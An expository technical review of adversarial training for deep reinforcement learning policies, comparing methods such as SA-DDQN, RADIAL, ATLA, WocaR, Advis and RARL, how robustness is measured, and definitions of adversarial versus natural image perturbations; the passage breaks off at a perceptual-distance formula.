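# Does adversarial training improve deep reinforcement learning policies? Generalisation costs and the link between adversarial and natural directions

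## What is being compared and how robustness is measured

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, often directly from a camera or screen image. Someone with access to the network can compute a change to its input that is too small for a person to notice but makes the network act badly. Adversarial training, the usual remedy, exposes the policy (the rule that picks the actions) to worst-case disturbances while it learns, or adds a term to the training loss that limits their effect. Vanilla training is standard reinforcement learning without either of these measures.

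*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) reports that, over a range of brightness increases in Atari video games, a policy trained with a robustness term in its loss lost nearly its whole score, while a vanilla policy lost almost nothing. This is surprising because one would expect a policy that withstands invisible pixel changes to cope at least as well as a vanilla policy when the screen gets slightly brighter. Whether the result counts against adversarial training depends on what "robustness" means, and papers use the word for several different measurements.

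### An Atari game as a decision process

Most of the evidence comes from Atari 2600 console games, which researchers run in an emulator. In Pong, the simplest of them, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a miss gives the other side a point. The final score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it lies between -21 and 21.

The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $p(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In Pong, the state consists of the positions and velocities of the ball and paddles, the actions are joystick positions, and the reward is the change in the score. A policy $\pi$ maps each state to an action,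 or to probabilities over actions.

A good policy collects a high return, which is the sum of rewards from the present step $t$ to the end of the game at step $T$:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{t'-t} r_{t'}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point won 100 steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return. Discounting matters mainly during training, because the test results in this literature are mostly undiscounted game scores.

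Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a neural network could learn such games from the screen alone. Their program had no access to the emulator's internal state, and a single frame of Pong does not reveal which way the ball is travelling, so they gave the network the last four frames, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The network estimates the action-value function $Q^*(s,a)$: the highest expected return that any strategy can achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$. This function satisfies the Bellman equation,

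$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\middle|\, s,a \right]$$

In words, the value of an action now is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. After each recorded move, the training algorithm compares the network's estimate $Q(s,a)$ with the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ and adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference. The resulting deep Q-network, or DQN, has one output for each action, and the policy takes the action with the highest output.

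Small disturbances can change the agent's choice at that last step. If "up" has an estimated value of 0.81 and "down" 0.80, a tiny change to the input can reverse their order, and if this happens as the ball arrives, the agent loses the point. Mnih and colleagues used one architecture and one training procedure for all their games, but the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a DQN trained for one game could not play another well. The dispute is about changes that leave a game looking practically the same to a human, not about transfer between games.

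### Changing the picture and changing the game

An observation perturbation changes what the policy observes but not the game itself. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) gave this setting its usual form in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. An adversary replaces the true state $s$ with a false one, $\nu(s)$. The policy chooses its action from $\nu(s)$, but the next state follows from $s$. They give the example of a car with a GPS error, which plans its route from the wrong position even though the error doesn't move the car or the wall it might hit.

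Without a limit the adversary could blank the screen, so Zhang and colleagues restrict it to a set $B(s)$ of inputs near the true one. In their experiments this set is a perturbation ball,

$$B(s) = \{\hat{s} : \|s - \hat{s}\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$$

The norm in the formula is the largest change to any single pixel or sensor value, so $\epsilon$ limits the size of each change but not how many values change. In the Atari experiments, pixel values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon = 1/255$, which is one step on the usual scale of 256 grey levels. Each change is small, but an adversary can change all 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 pixel values in the input used by Mnih and colleagues, each in whichever direction does the most harm.

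Adding one grey level to every pixel keeps an image within this ball of radius 1/255, but adding three does not. Korkmaz's comparison used brightness shifts from 3.1 to 20. If these are grey levels on the 0 to 255 scale, as shifts of 40 and more elsewhere in the same paper suggest, they all fall outside the ball, and adversarial training within it gives no guarantee against them. That could explain why adversarial training did not help, but not why the vanilla-trained policy did better, since vanilla training gives no such guarantee either.

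Changing the physics is a different kind of test. Zhang and colleagues explain that in a robust MDP, the agent sees the true state, but the transition rule varies within some set. This framework suits a robot whose mass or limb length differs from the simulated one. Making the ball faster in Pong would also change the transition rule. Shifting the picture by two pixels would change only what the agent sees, so the paddle would appear slightly out of place, but the ball would still bounce off its true position.

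*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than sixty test tasks, builds this separation into its software. One module disturbs what the agent observes (its state or its reward), a second disturbs the action before it reaches the environment, and a third alters the environment, for instance by adding wind or lengthening a simulated robot's torso from 0.3 to 0.5. How the disturbance arises is treated separately. It may be random noise, or an adversary may choose it to do harm. A brightness shift and an adversarial pixel pattern both act on the observation, but the attacker computes the pattern from a particular policy, while shifting the brightness requires no knowledge of the policy.

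### Four yardsticks

Researchers have used at least four measurements to support claims that one policy is more robust, or generalises better, than another.

| Yardstick | What differs from training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean return | Nothing | Score in unmodified Pong |
| Return under the perturbations trained against | The picture, by a worst-case change inside the perturbation ball | Score in Pong while an attacker alters each pixel by up to 1/255 |
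| Return under natural image changes | The picture, by a change chosen without knowledge of the policy | Score in Pong on a brighter, blurred or slightly rotated screen |
| Return under new physics or levels | The game or the body the policy controls | Distance walked by a robot with a longer torso |

Good results on one of these may not carry over to the next. Zhang and colleagues compared a vanilla DQN on Pong with their own method, which adds a robustness term to the loss and which later papers call SA-DDQN. Both scored a perfect 21 on the clean game. When an attacker could change each pixel by 1/255, the vanilla DQN scored -21, the worst possible result, while SA-DDQN still scored 21.

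Return under attack depends on the strength of the attack. Zhang and colleagues also tested a vanilla policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using several methods to search the same perturbation ball. The clean return was about 3,168. Random noise lowered it only to 2,915, an attack guided by a learned value estimate to 1,799, and their strongest attack to 734. A high return under attack may therefore only show that the attack was weak, so the figure means little unless the type of disturbance is known.

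The last two rows of the table cause most of the confusion, since papers call both of them generalisation. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out that work on Atari normally tests a policy on exactly the environment it trained on, which would be unacceptable in supervised learning, where test data is kept separate. Other benchmarks do separate training from testing. In Procgen, a suite of games with computer-generated levels, the standard protocol trains a policy on 200 levels and tests it on the full range. The Distracting Control Suite keeps the task the same but changes object colours or the camera angle. Kirk and colleagues conclude that generalisation refers to a class of problems, and that better generalisation in one setting could well mean worse generalisation in another. On that view, a policy could become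 more robust to pixel attacks and less robust to brighter light, but whether this happens, and how often, is an empirical question.

In Korkmaz's 2023 study, generalisation means return under natural image changes. The policies played the same games in training and testing, with no new levels or altered physics. Only the image changed, through brightness and contrast, blur, rotation, a small shift, perspective distortion or compression artefacts. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) also classifies the study under changed observations, in a scheme that sorts kinds of generalisation by which part of the MDP varies. The scheme includes "base generalization", which compares the returns of two policies in the same unmodified MDP, so even a difference in clean return qualifies. The claim that adversarial training harms generalisation can therefore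 mean different things, depending on which row of the table the evidence belongs to.

Few papers cover more than one or two rows. Korkmaz complains in a survey that work on robust training rarely uses the tests that other groups have proposed. Gu and colleagues similarly complain that researchers design robust policies for one type of disturbance and evaluate them in one-off environments. As a result, evidence on the whole question must come from separate experiments with different games, training methods and disturbances.

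### The impact score

Raw scores do not compare well across games, since 21 is perfect in Pong and close to nothing in BankHeist, a game of robbing banks, where a competent policy scores over 1,000. Korkmaz therefore reports the impact of a disturbance:

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\text{Score}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Score}_{\text{disturbed}}}{\text{Score}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Score}_{\text{min}}}$$

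Here $\text{Score}_{\text{min}}$ is the lowest score the game allows. Suppose a Pong policy scores 21 on the clean game and 0 under some disturbance. The minimum is -21, so the impact is (21 - 0) / (21 + 21) = 0.5, meaning the policy lost half of what it could lose. The impact is 0 if the score doesn't change and 1 if it falls to the minimum. Without subtracting the minimum, a fall from 21 to 0 would already look like a total loss. In Zhang and colleagues' BankHeist results, the vanilla DQN fell from 1,308 to 56 under attack and one version of SA-DDQN fell from 1,245 to 1,006. If the minimum is zero, the impacts are about 0.96 and 0.19.

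Impact measures each policy against its own clean score, which is a drawback when comparing training methods. In the Pong tests of Zhang and colleagues, an older form of adversarial training, which attacked the policy on half of its training frames, reached a clean score of only 10.1. If a disturbance brought both this policy and a perfect one down to 0, the impact would be 0.5 for the perfect policy and 10.1 / 31.1, or about 0.32, for the weaker one. The weaker policy would appear more robust even though their disturbed scores were equal. Kirk and colleagues raise a similar objection to measuring generalisation by the gap between training and test performance, because a model that performs at chance in both conditions has a gap of zero. Impact should therefore be reported with the raw scores. Differences near the top of its range also mean little, because two policies with impacts of 0.97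 and 1.0 have both failed almost completely.

### From adversarial images to attacks on policies

The concern began with image classifiers, when Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that changes invisible to people could make a network mislabel a picture. Goodfellow and colleagues soon showed that such changes could be computed with a single step along the sign of the loss gradient. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied this method to policies trained on four Atari games with three learning algorithms. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 cut the score by half or more, although a change that small disappears when the image is stored with the usual 256 levels. When they let the attacker make large changes to a few pixels instead, the best attack on one Pong frame was to draw a fake ball below the real one. In concurrent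 work on Pong, *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) compared computed changes with random noise. Noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected their policy, while computed changes succeeded at far lower levels. When they continued training the policy under attack, it learned to resist the perturbations, including some larger than any it had trained on. This preliminary result came from one game and one rather weak attack, but it was the first sign that training against perturbations might also work for policies.

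## How adversarially trained policies are trained

The simplest form of adversarial training attacks the policy while it learns with an ordinary algorithm. Kos and Song had early success with this method on Pong, but that success did not carry over to stronger attacks. Zhang and colleagues trained DQNs with attacks on half of the frames. When the test attack took ten gradient steps per frame, these DQNs scored -21 on Pong and 9.4 on BankHeist, no better than vanilla DQNs. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) suggests that the main weakness on Atari lies in the network, which extracts the wrong features from a slightly altered screen. If so, directly limiting how sharply the network's outputs can change helps more than training it on more altered screens.

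### A penalty on changed actions: SA-DDQN and SA-PPO

SA-DDQN, the 2020 method of Zhang and colleagues, rests on a theorem that an attacker can reduce the return by at most a constant times the largest change it can cause in the policy's action probabilities. The measure of change is total variation distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities with no overlap. The constant is $2[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]$ times the largest single reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but the discounted return cannot exceed 100 times that reward. The theorem therefore gives a useful bound only when the probabilities change by less than about one per cent. Its main use is to justify a penalty on such changes.

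A DQN always takes its top-rated action, so an attack either changes the choice completely or has no effect on it. SA-DDQN accordingly penalises inputs in the perturbation ball at which another action comes too close to the preferred one:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_s \max\Big\{ \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \max_{a \ne a^*(s)} \big[ Q_\theta(\hat{s},a) - Q_\theta(\hat{s},a^*(s)) \big],\; -c \Big\}$$

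Here $a^*(s)$ is the action with the highest value at the true observation, $c$ is a small positive constant, and the sum runs over a batch of recorded states. Training minimises this term together with the ordinary DQN loss.

Suppose $c = 0.1$ and the game has two actions, "up" and "down", which the network values at 2.0 and 1.5 at the true observation. At the worst point in the ball, the values are 1.6 for "up" and 1.9 for "down", so an attacker can reverse the choice and the penalty is 1.9 - 1.6 = 0.3. After some training, the values at the worst point are 1.75 for "up" and 1.70 for "down". The attack now fails, but the penalty is 1.70 - 1.75 = -0.05, which is still above -0.1, so training continues to widen the gap. Once "up" leads by at least 0.1 everywhere in the ball, the penalty stays at -0.1 and no longer affects the weights.

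The formula treats the action the network rates highest as the correct one. If that action is "up" and "up" is a bad move, the penalty makes the choice harder to change. The network learns which action is better only from the ordinary DQN loss, which depends on rewards.

Finding the worst point takes the most computation, because the ball has as many dimensions as the input has pixels. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for it by taking repeated small steps in the harmful direction and clipping the result back into the ball. It finds a bad point, which may not be the worst. Convex relaxation instead replaces each nonlinear unit of the network with simpler functions that bound it from above and below. This gives an upper limit on the penalty, and the true worst case stays at or below that limit as training lowers it.

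SA-PPO applies the same idea to robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as motor torques. It builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm in which the network outputs a probability distribution over actions. For a robot this is usually a bell curve with mean $\mu(s)$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The penalty is the divergence between the curve at the true observation and the curve at the worst observation in the ball:

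$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{PPO}} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\big)$$

Suppose an attack moves a single motor's mean torque from 0.5 to 0.8. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the penalty is ½ × (0.3/0.2)² = 1.125. If the standard deviation is 0.6, the penalty is only 0.125, because the two distributions overlap much more. The search for the worst input can't use plain gradient steps from the true observation, because the divergence is smallest there and its gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore use either convex relaxation or a search that adds random noise to each step.

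### Intervals through the network: RADIAL

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced RADIAL, the other adversarially trained method in Korkmaz's Atari comparison. RADIAL relies on interval bound propagation, which uses little compute to calculate a range that contains every output the network could give for inputs in the ball.

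Take one neuron that computes $\max(0,\, 2x_1 - 3x_2 - 0.1)$, with true inputs $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.2$. If an attacker can move each input by 0.1, then $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3. The weighted sum is smallest when $x_1$ is low and $x_2$ is high, because $x_2$ has a negative weight:

$$2(0.4) - 3(0.3) - 0.1 = -0.2$$

It is largest in the opposite case:

$$2(0.6) - 3(0.1) - 0.1 = 0.8$$

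Taking the maximum with zero turns the interval [-0.2, 0.8] into [0, 0.8], which becomes an input interval for the next layer. Repeating this for each layer gives a lower and an upper bound on every Q-value.

The bounds are safe but can be loose, because each step treats its inputs as if they could vary independently. If two neurons both compute the function above and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [-0.8, 0.8]. Such errors accumulate over layers, and RADIAL training partly consists of finding weights that keep the intervals narrow.

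Let $\underline{Q}$ and $\overline{Q}$ be the lower and upper bounds, $a$ the action taken and $y$ any alternative. The adversarial loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_y Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y) \cdot \max\big(0,\; \overline{Q}(s,y,\epsilon) - \underline{Q}(s,a,\epsilon) + \eta \big) \Big]$$

$$Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y) = \max\big(0,\, Q(s,a) - Q(s,y)\big), \qquad \eta = \tfrac{1}{2}\, Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)$$

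The second factor measures how far the alternative's interval overlaps that of the chosen action, plus a margin $\eta$. The weight $Q_{\text{diff}}$ penalises an overlap heavily when the alternative is much worse than the chosen action and lightly when it is nearly as good. Suppose "up" is worth 2.0, with an interval of [1.6, 2.4], and "down" is worth 1.5, with an interval of [1.2, 1.8]. The overlap term is 1.8 - 1.6 + 0.25 = 0.45, and the loss is 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225. If "down" were worth 1.98, with an interval of the same width, the overlap term would rise to 0.69 but the loss would fall to about 0.014.

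SA-DDQN's formula compares two actions at the same disturbed input, whereas RADIAL compares the highest value of one action with the lowest value of the other, and these may occur at different inputs. The RADIAL loss can therefore be positive even when no single disturbance changes which action the policy chooses.

Korkmaz prints the weight with the terms reversed, as $\max(0, Q(s,\hat{a}) - Q(s,a))$, where $\hat{a}$ is the alternative action. In the example this gives max(0, 1.5 - 2.0) = 0. As written, the adversarial loss would be zero whenever the policy took its preferred action, so training would do nothing to protect that choice. This is probably a notation error, and it isn't evidence that the tested RADIAL policies were trained with the wrong loss. The same paper adds the adversarial loss to the ordinary loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{nom}}$, whereas Oikarinen and colleagues use the weighted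 sum $\kappa \mathcal{L}_{\text{nom}} + (1-\kappa)\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$. For a fixed $\kappa$, the two forms differ only in scale and in the relative weight of the terms.

The overlap loss needs a finite list of actions, so it does not work for continuous control. For PPO, RADIAL uses the bounds to build a worst-case policy, which assigns the lowest possible probability to actions that turned out better than expected and the highest possible to those that turned out worse. Putting these probabilities into the PPO loss gives an upper bound on the loss under attack, which training minimises.

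### What "certified" covers

Both Atari methods train at a radius of 1/255. The kind of bound used in training can also certify actions afterwards. If the lower bound on the preferred action's value exceeds the upper bound on every other action's value, no disturbance in the ball can change the choice at that state. The action certification rate is the share of actions in a test game that can be certified this way. On Pong, Oikarinen and colleagues report rates of 0 for a vanilla DQN, 1.000 for SA-DDQN and 0.894 for RADIAL.

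When every action in a game is certified, an attacker cannot change the first action, so the second state is also unchanged, and so on to the end. The score is then safe from any attack of the certified size. This guarantee fails if only some actions are certified, because a single wrong action can lead to states that the undisturbed game never visited. On RoadRunner, SA-DDQN has a certification rate of 0.602 and scored 44,300 under a PGD attack at 1/255, close to its clean return. Oikarinen and colleagues also calculated a pessimistic score of 0, which assumes that the policy takes the lowest-valued action the bounds cannot rule out at each step. The true worst case could be anywhere between 0 and 44,300, since PGD may miss the best attack and the bounds may include impossible attacks.

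A certificate also covers only perturbations inside the ball, so a policy's behaviour beyond the certified radius has to be tested experimentally. At 5/255 on Pong, SA-DDQN fell to -19.75 despite its perfect certification rate at 1/255, while RADIAL, with the lower rate, still scored 21. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the usual term "certified defense" because they consider it misleading, as the method cannot provide certificates for data it has not seen. They also leave changes in brightness and contrast to future work and warn that non-experts may read too much into words like "robustness". The collapse on brighter screens that Korkmaz reports therefore violates no certificate, although it may well disappoint someone who expected "certified robust" to mean robust in general.

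### Adversaries that learn: ATLA

Limiting changes in the network's output does not help if the policy's plan is fragile. Zhang and colleagues (2021) show this with a small grid world that contains a goal and several traps. The agent stores its values in a table, with no neural network that could misread the input, and reaches the goal easily. But an adversary that can report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one can repeatedly steer the agent into a trap. A policy with memory, computed by a planning program that accounts for the false reports, almost eliminates the damage.

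Their training method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), looks for such weaknesses with a second reinforcement learner. The policy and the adversary pursue opposite sides of one objective:

$$\max_\pi \min_\nu \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t)), \quad \nu(s_t) \in B(s_t)$$

At each step, the adversary network receives the true state and outputs a change to it, which the program clips to fit within the ball of allowed changes. The policy acts on the altered state, and the adversary receives the negative of the policy's reward. Training alternates between improving the adversary with the policy fixed and improving the policy with the adversary fixed. The adversary learns only from outcomes, so it doesn't need access to the policy's weights or gradients. Unlike a gradient attack on a single frame, it can make a change that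 is harmless at first but leads to a large loss later.

Once the adversary is fixed, the policy sees a distorted version of the state, so past observations carry useful information. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained policies with a memory (LSTM) network. They tested the policies on four simulated robots and reported each one's lowest return across hundreds of attackers. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the lowest return was -872 for vanilla PPO, 2,511 for SA-PPO and 716 for ATLA with memory. Combining ATLA, memory and an SA-PPO-type penalty gave 3,765, the best result on that robot. For Hopper, ATLA with memory did better than SA-PPO, and raising the weight of SA-PPO's penalty did not close the gap. The network's sensitivity and the plan's fragility thus appear to be separate problems, and which one matters more depends on the task.

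ATLA offers no certificate of robustness, because the best adversary against a fixed policy is in theory the solution of an ordinary MDP, but a neural network trained by trial and error may not find it. Training a second learner also roughly doubles the samples and computation needed. On Atari, the adversary would have to choose a change to every pixel. A later version, PA-ATLA, makes this easier by having the adversary choose only a target action, after which a gradient step finds a disturbance that induces it.

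### Worst-case values without an attacker: WocaR

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, sought ATLA's long view without its second learner. They describe two routes home that both avoid a rock, one of which passes close to a bomb. A penalty on changed actions can keep deviations small on both routes, but next to the bomb even a small deviation is fatal. Their method, worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR), trains an extra network $\underline{Q}$ to estimate the return under the strongest attack. Its learning target resembles the DQN target:

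$$y = r + \gamma \min_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}(s',a')$$

The set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')$ contains the actions that an attacker could induce at the next state $s'$ with a disturbance inside the ball. Suppose three actions at $s'$ have worst-case values of 2.0, 1.5 and -1.0, and the attacker can induce only the first two. With no immediate reward and $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is 0.99 × 1.5 = 1.485. If the network were more sensitive and the attacker could also induce the third action, the target would drop to -0.99. The estimate therefore depends on both the danger of a state and the network's sensitivity there, and it requires no games beyond those already recorded in ordinary training.

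The full training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \kappa_{\text{wst}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{wst}} + \kappa_{\text{reg}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

The first part is the ordinary loss. Minimising $\mathcal{L}_{\text{wst}}$ makes the policy more likely to choose actions with a high worst-case value. The last part penalises changes in action, much as SA-PPO does, but weights the penalty at each state by the difference between the best and worst Q-values. In Pong, this weight is high when the ball is close to the agent's paddle and low when the choice of action hardly matters.

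If WocaR had the exact set of inducible actions and solved the equation exactly, it would obtain the true worst-case return. Convex relaxation gives a larger set, so the exact solution would be a lower bound on that return. In practice a neural network only approximates this solution, so the result is an uncertified estimate. It still seems to help against strong attacks. On BankHeist at 3/255, against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, SA-DDQN scored 489 points, RADIAL 508 and WocaR 754. Liang and colleagues also trained each Atari method for 6 million frames on the same hardware, which took about 35 hours for SA-DDQN, 17 for RADIAL and 18 for WocaR. Oikarinen and colleagues report the same times for SA-DDQN and RADIAL, and note that RADIAL's total includes a phase of standard training.

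### Reweighting ordinary games: Advis

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, remove WocaR's extra network as well. Their method, Advis, estimates the return under attack by counting ordinary recorded games differently. It first uses bounds on the network's outputs to calculate worst-case action probabilities $\pi^{\text{wc}}$, as RADIAL does for PPO. It then weights each recorded game by how much more or less likely its actions would have been under those probabilities:

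$$\hat{J}(\pi^{\text{wc}}) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( \prod_t \frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)} \Big) R(\tau_i)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that played the games, and $R(\tau_i)$ is the return of game $i$. Suppose a game has a single move, and the policy picks a good action worth 1 point with probability 0.8 and a bad one worth nothing with probability 0.2. An attack could change these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose also that 100 games are recorded without an attack, and the policy picks the good action in 80 of them. Each of those 80 games gets a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and the other 20 add nothing. The estimate is 80 × 0.75 / 100 = 0.6, which is the expected score under attack.

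Training can maximise the estimated worst-case return under attack, or it can penalise the difference between that estimate and the ordinary return. One version of the penalty applies only when the estimate is below the ordinary return, because early in training it is sometimes higher.

The weights multiply over a long game. A ratio of 0.95 at each of 100 steps gives a total weight of about 0.006, so a few games can dominate the average. Andam and colleagues therefore calculate the estimate over short windows, cap extreme weights and enlarge the ball gradually during training. For continuous actions, the worst-case probabilities come from two differently shifted bell curves, one for good actions and one for bad. These probabilities need not add up to one, so they may not correspond to any actual policy. The estimate is useful for training but does not certify a minimum return.

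Advis needs no additional games or auxiliary networks. It was tested on simulated robots, so its results are not direct evidence about Atari. Andam and colleagues report the best worst-case performance among the methods they compared, using 2,328 learned attackers per policy, whereas earlier work typically used 30 to 200. They also found that the attacker settings most harmful to one policy are often ineffective against another. Some earlier robustness figures may therefore be too high because nobody tuned the attacker to the policy being tested.

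### Adversaries that push: RARL

All the methods so far disturb what the policy observes. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, disturb the physical system. Their starting point is that a simulator never matches the real robot exactly, and that one can treat the mismatch as extra forces. In their method, RARL, a learned adversary applies such forces, for instance to the foot of the Hopper robot, while the policy learns to walk. The objective has the same form as ATLA's, but the policy sees the true state and the adversary's move changes the next one:

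$$\max_\pi \min_\nu \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \quad f_t \sim \nu(\cdot \mid s_t), \quad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, f_t)$$

Here $f_t$ is the force, and the adversary again receives the negative of the policy's reward. The policy and the adversary take turns training, as in ATLA. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes variants in which the adversary adds noise to the agent's actions or periodically takes control. With a fixed adversary, the policy learns in an ordinary MDP with slightly different physics, which is easier than learning from distorted observations, as in ATLA.

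If both players always made their best moves, they would reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither gains by changing strategy alone. Alternating training may not reach this equilibrium. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) reports that earlier work found instability and convergence difficulties even in simple linear systems with quadratic costs. RARL does not use a bounded set of changes to an image and gives no assurance of robustness to altered pixels, while SA-DDQN gives no assurance of robustness to altered forces.

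Every family of methods also requires choosing how strong to make the adversary. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) points out that if the adversary acts at random, RARL reduces to ordinary training and produces a less robust policy. An attack that is too strong can destroy so much information that the task becomes impossible. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore varies the attack's strength according to how critical each state is, so that the policy can still solve the task.

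The table sets the methods side by side. The hours refer to the Atari runs that Liang and colleagues timed.

| Method | Disturbance in training | Guarantee | Cost in computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DDQN, SA-PPO | Worst observation in the ball, found by search or bounds | Where bounds prove it: same action in the ball (SA-DDQN) or a limited change of action (SA-PPO) | About 35 hours for SA-DDQN |
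| RADIAL | All observations in the ball, covered by intervals | Where bounds prove it: same action in the ball, for a finite list of actions | About 17 hours |
| ATLA | Observation in the ball, chosen by a learned adversary | None | Roughly double the samples and computation |
| WocaR | No attack carried out; a network estimates the worst-case return | Lower bound on return in theory, an estimate in practice | About 18 hours; one extra network |
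| Advis | No attack carried out; reweighted games give the estimate | None | Output bounds at each update; no extra games or networks |
| RARL | Physical forces, chosen by a learned adversary | None in practice; an equilibrium if both players are perfect | A second policy to train |

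## Adversarial and natural directions: definitions and geometry

Korkmaz compares different kinds of changes to the screen, such as a computed pixel pattern and a slight rotation. Both count as high-sensitivity directions if the picture stays perceptually close to the original while the policy's return drops sharply. A stricter version of the definition also requires that the change not depend on the policy.

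### Two definitions

Let $\xi(s,\pi)$ be the change added to observation $s$ while policy $\pi$ is playing, and let $\mathcal{P}(s,\hat{s})$ be the perceptual distance between two images. Korkmaz writes $\epsilon$ for the largest distance allowed. The formulas here use $\rho$, because $\epsilon$ already stands for the radius of the perturbation ball. Under Definition 3.1, $\xi$ is a $(\rho,\delta)$-high-sensitivity direction function for $\pi$ if it meets two conditions:

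$$\mathcal{P}\big(s,\; s+\xi(s,\pi)\big) \le \rho \quad \text{for every state } s$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t+\xi(s_t,\pi))}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \;<\; \delta \cdot \mathbb{E}_{a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, for example, the disturbed return must be less than a tenth of the clean return. The function may use anything about the policy, including its weights, so this definition covers adversarial attacks.

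In Definition 3.2, which covers natural directions, the change $\xi(s)$ depends only on the observation and must meet both conditions for every policy in some set $\Pi$. Korkmaz reports brightness shifts that ruin an adversarially trained policy but barely affect a vanilla one. Such a shift meets the definition if $\Pi$ contains only the adversarially trained policy, but not if it contains both. The definition therefore covers changes that harm every policy in a group, whereas the comparison of training methods depends on changes that harm some policies and spare others.

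The word "direction" suggests a fixed arrow in the space of images, but $\xi$ is a rule that assigns a change to each state. Changing brightness and contrast turns $s$ into $\alpha s + \beta$, so the change is

$$\xi(s) = (\alpha - 1)s + \beta$$

Korkmaz used $\alpha = 1.2$ and $\beta = 40$ in BankHeist. These values raise a pixel at 50 by 50 and a pixel at 150 by 70, so different frames move in different directions. Only a pure brightness shift, with $\alpha = 1$, adds the same amount to every pixel of every frame.

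The condition on returns fails when the clean return is negative. If a weak Pong policy loses by 10 points on average, then with $\delta = 0.5$ and no discounting, the disturbed return must be below -5. The clean return of -10 already satisfies this, so leaving the picture unchanged would count as a high-sensitivity direction, as would a change that improved the score to -6. The impact score avoids this problem because it measures both scores from the game's minimum. Korkmaz's experiments use impact, so the flaw affects the definition more than the results.

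The experiments also relax the first condition. The definition limits the perceptual distance at every state, but Korkmaz's algorithm returns the average distance over a run. A run with a low average can still include some frames that look quite different from the originals.

### Measuring perceptual distance

Pixel differences are a poor guide to what people notice. Blurring a photograph, for instance, changes the pixel values little and its appearance a lot. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, a different group from the one behind SA-DDQN, therefore compared images by the activations they produce in a vision network. Their measure is called learned perceptual image patch similarity, or LPIPS:

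$$\mathcal{P}(s,\hat{s}) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\| w_l \odot \big(y^l_{hw}(s) - y^l_{hw}(\hat{s})\big) \big\|_2^2$$

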